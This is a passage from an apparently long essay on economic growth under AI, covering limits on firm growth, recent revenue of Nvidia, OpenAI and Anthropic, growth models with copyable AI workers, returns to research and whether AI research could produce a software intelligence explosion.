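The theory takes its exponent of 0.85 from the data, so the fit does little to explain why growth slows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the slowdown could come from constraints inside the company, such as the difficulty of managing a large organisation, or from competition and limited market size. Small errors in the exponent also greatly change the predicted growth. Assets would grow as t^5 at an exponent of 0.80 and as t^10 at 0.90. At exactly 1, growth would be exponential and Gibrat's hypothesis would hold on average.

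The budget also leaves out dividends, share buybacks and sales of new shares, all of which change how much money a firm has to invest. And the curve describes an average. Coca-Cola followed it closely, but Apple grew much faster.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish companies from cities, nations and markets, whose growth is often exponential. The American stock market grew exponentially even though the average company in it did not. Their model does not cover the entry and exit of firms, but they think this turnover probably explains the difference. When an old company slows, workers and investors can move to a younger one that is still growing fast. An economy can therefore keep a steady growth rate while every firm in it slows, so the record of large firms is poor evidence of a limit on economies.

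### The ceiling on market share

A firm that keeps growing faster than its market eventually has no market share left to gain, however well its managers or machines run it. A firm should be compared with an economy by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. The value added by all producers sums to roughly GDP, while their total sales count the same goods several times as they pass from supplier to supplier.

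Suppose a firm produces 1 percent of an economy's value added and grows by 20 percent a year, while the economy grows by 4 percent. The firm's share rises by a factor of 1.20/1.04 each year. The time until it equals the whole economy is

ln(100) / ln(1.20/1.04) ≈ 32 years.

The firm's share of the economy would pass 10 percent after 16 years and 50 percent after 27. Long before year 32, when its share would reach 100 percent, the firm would have to slow down or raise the economy's growth rate.

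Most firms reach the ceiling much sooner because they sell to one industry. A company with a fifth of its market, growing at 20 percent in a market that grows at 4 percent, would have the whole market after 11 years. It could then enter other markets, as Amazon did, but it would have to compete with the firms already there.

An economy as a whole has no such ceiling, because its output is also income for the people and firms in it. They can buy more as output rises, so the economy can grow without taking customers from anyone. A firm run entirely by AI would face the same ceiling as one run by people, but this would not prevent a machine society from growing quickly.

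### Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that sell AI and the chips it runs on are the hardest current test of this record. The table converts quarterly and monthly revenue to a yearly rate and does not adjust for inflation.

| Company | Period | Revenue at start ($ billion a year) | Revenue at end ($ billion a year) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | two years to early 2025 | about 28 | over 112 | more than doubled twice |
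| Nvidia | Aug–Oct 2025 to Aug–Oct 2026 | 228 | 463 | +103% |
| OpenAI | 2024 to 2025 | 3.7 | 13.1 | about +255% |
| OpenAI | third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | about 14 | about 40 | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | end of September to end of November 2026 | about 50 | about 50 | roughly flat |
| Anthropic | end of 2025 to early 2026 | under 10 | 30 | more than tripled |

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is the clearest exception to the rule that large firms grow slowly. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts Nvidia's revenue for the quarter ending in October at $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. Even if revenue stopped growing now, Nvidia's growth over the five years from early 2023 would average about 75 percent a year. *The Base Rate Book* has 4,472 five-year records that began with sales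 above $25 billion, and only one shows growth of more than 45 percent a year.

Size alone therefore does not prevent very fast growth, at least for a few years. Nvidia's market was itself expanding rapidly, an advantage that McKinsey Quarterly also found among earlier fast growers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found only two firms besides Nvidia that had doubled their revenue in a year from a base above $10 billion, the drug maker Gilead Sciences and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Revenue at both levelled off and fell within two years.

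Nvidia is also large enough for the market-share ceiling to matter. Its quarterly net income of $65.3 billion comes to $261 billion a year, nearly 1 percent of American GDP, and its value added is larger because it includes wages and taxes. If profits kept doubling each year while the economy grew by 5 percent before inflation, they would equal American GDP in about seven years. Nvidia sells worldwide, but reaching world output would take only about two more years. The company already expects some slowing. It forecasts revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, a rise of 12 percent, after a 20 percent rise in the latest quarter. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company expects 75 percent growth in the next fiscal year.

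OpenAI started from a much smaller base, with revenue running at $3.4 billion a year in June 2024, according to FutureSearch. Its early growth was exceptional but not unique. Epoch AI found four American companies that grew from under $1 billion in revenue to over $10 billion in three years without relying mainly on mergers: Moderna, Cheniere, Uber and Google. Of these, only Google later reached $100 billion. The fastest American companies took seven years to grow from about $10 billion to $100 billion, while ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch AI compiled these lists partly by querying AI models, so it may have missed some cases.

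OpenAI plans to grow much faster than these precedents. In early 2026 it forecast revenue of $284 billion in 2030, which would require it to grow 85 percent a year from 2025. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, had examined a lower forecast of $200 billion, or about 73 percent a year. Since 1950, no American public company that began with at least $6.5 billion in sales had grown even that fast for five years.

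The data in *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) already include the companies that grew with the integrated circuit and the commercial internet, which weakens some investors' objection that a new technology makes such comparisons worthless. Mauboussin and Callahan do accept that AI firms' products are being adopted unusually fast and that the record can change, as it did with Amazon. Most of the fastest-growing companies in their data grew that fast by buying other companies. America Online came closest to the growth OpenAI had planned for 2024 to 2029, and it did so by merging with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own.

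The latest reports on OpenAI are mixed. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. In December, Fortune relayed a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The $50 billion is not comparable with the $70 billion widely reported in September, which counted sales through partners in full, according to a later Axios report.

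Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, especially for a company that nearly tripled its revenue over the previous year. Semafor made a similar point in April, when OpenAI's revenue was also disappointing investors. OpenAI may still find ways to earn money from the many users, out of nearly one billion, who pay nothing. Still, its revenue would have to grow by well over 50 percent a year to reach $284 billion in 2030. *The Base Rate Book* has 5,197 three-year records for firms that began with more than $25 billion in sales, and only 14 of them show growth of more than 45 percent a year.

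Mauboussin and Callahan note that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in early 2026, more than triple the rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, so its figures look larger next to OpenAI's than they would if both companies used the same accounting. A few months of growth at that pace cannot show whether Anthropic will avoid the usual slowdown.

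These companies are not independent examples of fast growth, because much of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres built to serve AI developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's planned projects with Nvidia and two other chip companies would cost roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. OpenAI's future revenue is expected to help pay for them, so if it falls short, Nvidia could lose sales.

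## Workers that can be copied

Labour is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*. AI that could do a worker's job would change this, because its owner could copy it onto as many chips as they could buy.

### Investment with a fixed workforce

Solow's model adds an equation for capital to the production function. Each year people save a fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction d of the existing capital wears out, a loss that economists call depreciation. Dividing the yearly change in capital by the capital stock gives

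growth of K = s / (K/Y) − d.

The ratio K/Y measures the value of the capital stock in years of output. Suppose a country saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year and has capital worth three years of output. Its capital then grows by 3.3 percent a year. If technology and the workforce stay fixed and the exponent on capital is one third, output grows by only 1.1 percent a year.

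Capital grows faster than output, so replacing worn-out machines takes a larger share of each year's saving. Once capital is worth five years of output, replacement takes all the saving and growth stops, with output 29 percent higher than at the start. If the country then doubled its saving rate to 50 percent, output would eventually rise by another 41 percent and stop again.

### Machines that do the work of labour

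Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. People can then expand every main input by investing, so twice the capital produces twice the output and K/Y stays constant. Writing v for that constant, output grows at the same rate as capital:

growth of Y = s/v − d.

With the same saving and depreciation, and capital still worth three years of output, growth is again 3.3 percent a year, but now it does not fade. If capital is worth only one year of output, growth is 20 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would require capital worth less than nine months of output. If capital is worth three years of output, even an economy that saved everything it produced would grow by only 28 percent a year.

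Copyable labour therefore removes the diminishing returns to capital that slow growth in Solow's model, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth. The growth rate depends on how much output each unit of capital can produce. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret this quantity, 1/v, as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, growth accelerates, and the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which automation and capital accumulation together make output infinite in finite time.

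Machines could speed up growth even if they were imperfect substitutes for people. In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, this requires only an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, though current estimates are one or below. They also consider an economy where machines can build other machines unaided but consumer goods still need human work. If the production of consumer goods follows a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of one third on capital, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If that stock grew by 20 percent a year, consumption would grow by less than 7 percent a year.

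### The price of an artificial worker

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how cheap artificial workers would have to be for explosive growth. Their model has no technological progress and constant returns to scale, so doubling all inputs doubles output. Labour has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3, and investment can increase both. They took a rough estimate of the human brain's computing speed, 10^15 operations a second, and priced that much computing at 2023 rates, which came to about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output would grow by 30 percent a year, before depreciation.

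American data illustrate why growth would be so fast. The country had about $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers, and produced $20 trillion a year. In the model, the best division of the same $70 trillion would be $21 trillion in ordinary capital and the rest in 3.3 billion AI workers. Output would then be about $106 trillion a year, so capital would be worth about eight months of output instead of three and a half years.

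The result depends heavily on the price. The table applies Erdil and Besiroglu's formula to three prices, with a saving rate of 20 percent:

| Cost of one AI worker | Capital, in years of output | Growth before depreciation (% a year) | Growth after 5% depreciation (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0.7 | 30 | 25 |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 13 | 8 |
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 6 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the result if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, which is within the range of published estimates. Robots could raise the cost by a similar amount. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of the calculation but mention industrial robots costing about $100,000 each. But they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. At that pace, the $150,000 worker would cost less than $10,000 after a decade.

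Depreciation matters just as much, since chips become obsolete much sooner than buildings. If all capital lost 30 percent of its value each year, the economy in the top row would stop growing, and it would have to save 40 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much. They also find that delays of a few years in turning savings into working machines would slow growth but not stop it.

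Machines could replace workers even at prices far too high for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages eventually make even an expensive robot worth building. On the American figures above, a machine that could do everything a worker does and lasted as long as other capital would be worth buying at any price below about $900,000. At prices between $15,000 and about $900,000, machines would take over human work while growth stayed below 30 percent.

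### Whether people would save enough

All of these calculations assume a fixed saving rate. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what would make people invest enough for very fast growth. People prefer consumption now to consumption later, and they value an extra dollar less when they expect to be richer. Investors therefore require

return = discount rate + risk aversion × growth of consumption per person.

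Hanson puts the discount rate, which measures impatience, at about 3 percent a year and risk aversion at about one. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, investors require a return of 5 percent. If it grew by 30 percent a year, they would require 33 percent.

This requirement holds the economy back in what Hanson calls the slow growth mode. Better technology makes more projects worth funding, so people save more, but the market return barely changes. A few extremely good projects don't help much either, because investors race to be first and use up the extra profit by starting too early. Growth depends on the return from the worst project that investors still fund. A new technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital to raise that return much, and Hanson doubted in this essay that any single technology could do that quickly.

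The fast growth mode begins when saving approaches an upper limit. Investors receive only part of the benefit from their projects, since others can copy a new product or method. With risk aversion of one, the total return that a project must produce, including the part that goes to others, is

total return = (discount rate − population growth) / (investors' share − saving rate).

Hanson assumed that investors receive half of the total return and that the population grows by 1.4 percent a year. The required return is then 10 percent at a saving rate of 34 percent, counting education and research as saving, and 160 percent at a saving rate of 49 percent. So once technology offers returns that high, saving can hardly rise further, and growth depends on the technology.

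Hanson extrapolated his estimates of saving since 1750 and suggested that the economy might reach the fast mode around 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the trend rested on three usable data points, and that people may have saved more because plague and confiscation had become less likely. Hanson said he had offered the extrapolation mainly to show where the economy had been within his model, and he did not defend the date.

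The limit could be weaker in a machine society. Hanson attributes human impatience to evolution, partly because a child shares only half of a parent's genes, and AI agents that owned capital need not be as impatient. Human owners would also have strong reasons to save, because in the linear economy with capital worth three years of output, machines return 28 percent a year after depreciation. If investors kept the full return, they would save about 91 percent of output under Hanson's rule, and growth would be 25 percent. No country saves close to that much, so the theory may greatly overstate how people respond to high returns. Trammell and Korinek accept that saving could rise or fall, but they find that under standard preferences it could not fall fast enough to prevent acceleration if machines kept becoming more productive.

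Automation also changes who earns the income that people save. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that automation could reduce wages, which would reduce the workers' savings that help pay for more automation. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine income alone can finance further automation. An economy can move towards that point even while automation lowers its total output, if enough income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. People who live mainly on capital income currently save more than those who live on wages, according to research that Trammell and Korinek cite.

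### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson worked out what would happen if one technology did apply to almost every kind of work. He had circulated an early version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), a few months after the essay. With his illustrative values, the production function is

Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02.

M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. L is labour, the number of human workers plus machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all inputs less than doubles output. Hanson chose these exponents to keep his estimates conservative, although he also assumed that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready immediately.

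At first intelligent machines cost too much to build, and growth is

(growth of A + 0.25 × population growth + 0.02 × fall in computer prices) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02).

Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 35 percent a year at a continuous rate. Growth is then 4.3 percent, which doubles output every 16 years. Once machines are cheap enough to replace workers, people build as many as the economy can profitably use. Population growth drops out of the equation, and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

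(growth of A + 0.27 × fall in computer prices) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27).

This gives a growth rate of 45 percent, with output doubling every 18 months. Wages fall along with computer prices, possibly below what a human needs to live on, though people who own a constant share of capital still become richer.

Most of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed flat, the second formula would give 4.3 percent growth, compared with 2.9 percent from the first. Hanson's inputs have diminishing returns even when all of them grow together, so copying workers cannot sustain growth without some continuing improvement.

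The main result holds under several changes to the model. If some jobs with a combined exponent of 0.05 always require humans, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. A version in which computers take over jobs gradually also produces much faster growth. But when Hanson lets technology and computers improve with production experience, the results become very sensitive to small changes. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate.

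### Land and other fixed inputs

Diminishing returns would also come back if production needed something that nobody could make more of, such as land, the example Trammell and Korinek use. If land is essential and machines substitute poorly for it, its fixed supply eventually stops growth, and landowners receive nearly all income. They think a limit that strict is unlikely to matter soon, because natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income. They therefore focus on the Cobb–Douglas case, where land slows growth but never stops it.

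In that case, the steady growth rate equals total factor productivity growth divided by land's share of income. Today capital receives about a third of income and the other two thirds goes to inputs that investment cannot increase, so productivity growth of 1 percent supports output growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced all human labour and land received 5 percent of income, the same productivity growth would eventually support output growth of 20 percent.

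The economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. With saving of 25 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and capital initially worth three years of output, growth would start at about 4 percent a year and reach only 8 percent after 55 years. Growth would be fast much sooner if machines were cheap, because capital would be worth fewer years of output from the start.

### Increasing returns

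In their other main argument, Erdil and Besiroglu consider new technology. Copying every factory and worker should double output even without new technology, because a second factory can use the same design as the first. If the larger economy also does more research, technology improves and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it makes the growth rate rise over time. Davidson thinks the same feedback accelerated growth before about 1880, when more output still led to more people.

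The condition for accelerating growth is

b + r > 1.

Here b measures the returns to the physical inputs that investment can increase, and it equals one if doubling those inputs doubles output. The returns to research, r, are the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r, taken from American data. The estimate already reflects the growing difficulty of research. With that value of r, growth would accelerate at any b above 0.68. If b is one, doubling both the physical inputs and research multiplies output by 2.5.

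They concede that no theoretical argument can establish b, because some important inputs may be impossible to expand. If AI can do nearly all human work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 percent, and they consider any estimate under 20 percent unreasonably low.

### Hammond's objections

The economist Samuel Hammond rejects this reasoning in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to accelerate growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year. His main objection is that the models are too sensitive to returns to capital. If returns are even slightly below one, growth eventually fades, and if they are slightly above one, output accelerates towards infinity. Hanson's version with learning from experience clearly shows this sensitivity.

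Davidson's report, written two years earlier, gives a partial answer. Most growth models that explain steady exponential growth also need some parameter to have exactly the right value. Continued growth of 2 percent a year is therefore no safer a prediction than acceleration, at least on theoretical grounds.

A better reply is that growth would slow very gradually if returns to capital were slightly below one. Suppose returns are 0.95, technology never improves, and capital starts at the value of one year of output. With the same saving and depreciation as before, output grows by 19 percent in the first year. Growth takes about 115 years to fall to 7 percent, by which time output is half a million times larger. Physical limits would stop growth long before then.

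Hammond also expects the returns to research to fall from 0.32 towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows, unless there is a major breakthrough. He compares AI workers to migrant labourers in Qatar, who are so numerous that each additional worker is worth little. The comparison fits an economy that adds workers while its other inputs stay fixed, but the models expand capital along with labour. His doubt about research is harder to dismiss. If r were 0.1, growth would accelerate only if b were above 0.9. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from cheap AI workers would be unaffected, since it assumes no technological progress.

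For the same reason, that argument does not depend on increasing returns in one firm or city adding up across a whole economy, which Hammond also disputes. His example is a pizzeria that becomes more productive as it grows, until customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, a new product that has to start from a smaller scale. Davidson gives some weight to a model in which new firms absorb increasing returns in much this way, but the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real markets have become more concentrated.

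Finally, Hammond argues that production is worthless unless someone wants to consume it, and that people have limited time and appetites. This could eventually limit measured growth, but probably not in the first few decades. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that, in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

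## Research that gets harder

Copied workers could multiply output with today's technology, but a frontier economy needs new inventions to keep growing for decades. How far AI could speed up invention depends largely on r, the returns to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32 for the American economy. The number comes from a standard model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, research produces new technology according to

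dA/dt = c R^l A^f

The left side is how fast technology, A, is improving. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent l measures how well researchers work in parallel. If l is one, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. Usually l is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent f measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made and the remaining ones take more work.

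Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth of A = c R^l A^(f−1)

If f is below one, a fixed research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth as A rises. So research can get harder in the economist's sense even if past discoveries help. If f is one half, a more advanced economy makes larger absolute improvements each year, but they are a smaller percentage of what it already has.

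### Growth that needs ever more researchers

For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. That happens when

growth of A = l/(1−f) × growth of R.

The fraction l/(1−f) is r. If r is 0.32 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, total factor productivity grows by about 1.3 percent a year and output per person by about 1.9 percent. Both rates are close to historical American growth, as expected, since r was estimated from American data.

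If research effort stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but more and more slowly. With l at one, productivity growth would halve to about 0.6 percent after 25 years and fall below 0.3 percent after a century.

Research effort can grow because a larger share of people do research or because there are more people. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to Goldschlag and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. But the share cannot rise forever, so long-run growth depends on population. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) derives this result for a version of Solow's model with a research sector, in which population growth sets the long-run growth rate, while saving more or doing more research mainly raises the level of output.

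This makes falling birth rates a problem for growth. Women in most rich countries now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to keep the population constant. If the number of researchers shrank by 0.5 percent a year, technology in the example above would level off at about twice its starting value, and output per person at just under three times. More people in poorer countries could take up research and delay this slowdown for decades, but they could not prevent it if the world's population kept shrinking.

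With AI researchers, growth would no longer depend on births. But it might not speed up, because the AIs would also use up the easy discoveries faster.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the cost of a skilled worker.

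"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares research effort with its results in several fields, and finds that effort generally grew much faster. The clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For crops, the paper compares research on seeds and farming with yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. For medicine, it measures results by newly approved drugs and by the years of life gained as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease.

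US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year, according to a summary of the study *Ideas are getting harder to find*. Together, these figures imply that the economic growth rate fell by almost half. Some of the measured decline in research productivity therefore reflects the slowdown in US growth, whatever caused it.

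Returns to research effort also vary widely among fields where research is getting harder. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density, so r was about 5 for chips, compared with 0.32 for the whole economy. Chip density and total factor productivity measure very different things, and doubling density does not double incomes. But if AI researchers run on chips, density is closer to what matters, because better chips mean more researchers.

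### The burden of knowledge

One reason research gets harder is specific to humans. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that each generation of inventors has more to learn before reaching the frontier of knowledge. People can respond by studying longer or by specialising, but longer study leaves fewer years for research, and specialists have to work in larger teams. In data on American inventors, he found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all increased over time.

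AI would largely escape this burden. A developer trains a model once and then copies it, so new copies need no education. One model can also cover more fields than any person, and experienced copies do not retire.

The other reason, that easy discoveries get used up, would apply to machines too. Some easy gains in AI research have already been made. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a developer can do only once. The studies of chips, crops and medicine measure the combined effect of both reasons. If the burden of knowledge accounts for much of that effect, estimates from human research understate what AI researchers could do.

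### Patents and firm growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual interpretation of the American data. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and examined separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, two steps that Bloom and his co-authors had combined for the economy as a whole.

They found no general decline at either step. Average patents per unit of research input have risen. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, a relationship that has stayed fairly steady. The decline is in the growth that remains after accounting for patents, so something has been slowing firms down regardless of how much they invent.

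The number of patents is an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may patent smaller inventions than they used to. This is less of a worry because the link between patents and growth has stayed steady, and a rise in trivial patents should have weakened it. But a patent can also raise measured output per worker by letting a firm charge more, even if the firm produces nothing extra. The patent results also don't overturn the evidence on chips, where Bloom and his co-authors measured the technology directly.

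They do cast doubt on estimates for the whole economy. Dividing national growth by national research effort counts every drag on growth as a decline in research productivity. Goldschlag (who worked on both pieces) and Ozimek suggest that growth may be held back by ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, fewer start-ups because the labour force grows more slowly, and rules that protect established firms. An article in Asterisk magazine similarly suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. If such drags are large, the true value of r is above 0.32.

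Goldschlag and Ozimek conclude that millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom, because a shortage of ideas did not hold growth back. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic given the finding it rests on. If the link between patents and growth has held steady, more ideas should still add growth, and the drag would be about as large as before. The link might weaken if firms had to absorb ten times as many inventions a year, but the data include no period when that happened.

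### When AI does the research

Suppose now that AI does all the research needed to improve AI software. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A times a constant gives

dA/dt = k A^(l+f)

Here k combines the constants, including the fixed number of chips. The growth rate of A is k A^(l+f−1), so as technology improves, growth speeds up if l + f is above one, stays steady if it equals one, and slows down if it is below one. As long as f is below one, l + f is above one exactly when r is above one.

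Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−l−f) times as long as the one before. With a sum of 1.2 the factor is 0.87, and with 0.8 it is 1.15. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year:

| l + f | Second doubling (years) | Tenth doubling (years) | All ten doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 20 |

In the top row, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing, yet AI software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 20 years. Progress that falls short of the threshold can therefore still be fast by ordinary standards.

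This threshold is stricter than the condition b + r > 1 for a whole economy because it applies when the number of chips is fixed, while an economy can also spend its extra output on more machines, including chips. If progress accelerates with a fixed number of chips, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion.

### Estimates for AI software

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. They found that software probably improves faster, which puts r above one. Their range was 1 to 4. Tadepalli collects other estimates and adds a new one:

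| Technology | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

If researchers never duplicated work (l = 1), the chess estimate would correspond to a sum of about 0.8 and the higher vision estimate to about 1.2. All of these estimates are far above the 0.32 for the whole economy, so AI software is an unusually promising field for this kind of feedback. But most of the ranges include both acceleration and slowdown, so it's unclear which side of the threshold AI software is on.

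The simple equation also treats many weak researchers as a perfect replacement for one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The alternative is to separate efficiency, the research output that a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to humans slow research if capability doesn't improve, and a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't.

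Tadepalli measured capability by time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. Capability is therefore probably improving fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of one. Returns to efficiency are 1.07, barely above the threshold.

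Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how well those ranges capture quantities that nobody has measured. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

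### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's model (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If it is above one, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing better experiments, and the threshold is still l + f > 1. If it is below one, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, and progress accelerates only if f alone is above one. Whitfill and Wu find an f above one implausible, because a fixed team of humans would then have produced accelerating progress without AI.

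Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the ratio of computing power to staff rose by about 2.6 percent for every 1 percent fall in that relative price. This suggests that the two are good substitutes. But larger models also make each realistic experiment more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that computing power can hardly replace staff at all.

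Twenty-seven observations are too few to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio could distort both results, but only if the true ratio changed over time.

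### The feedback so far

Humans still do much of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They assume r is about one, in which case progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

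Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity rose by no more than about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's best models gained about 16 points between early 2025 and spring 2026, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think was probably an overestimate. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to meet the threshold.

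The average over that period probably understates the current effect, since later models have helped researchers much more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### The time each round takes

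Even above the threshold, technology could not become infinite in eight years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the infinite result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Researchers design a better system, train it and use it to help develop the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, and each adds a finite improvement. Growth can still accelerate, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the length of each round shrinks towards zero fast enough.

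Ord thinks it very unlikely that they could. In a more plausible course, growth is steady at first, at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and shortens the rounds. It becomes steady again at a much higher rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off as the possible improvements run out. Ord also notes that these models mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out gains from making each AI more intelligent, so progress could be faster than they predict.

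A few years of accelerating progress would not be enough to predict how long the acceleration will last. Monthly growth could rise from 10 percent to 20 and then 30 whether the acceleration had long to run or was about to end because rounds of research could hardly get any shorter.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI has already made mathematical research much faster. In 2026, AI systems settled a series of problems that had been open for decades.

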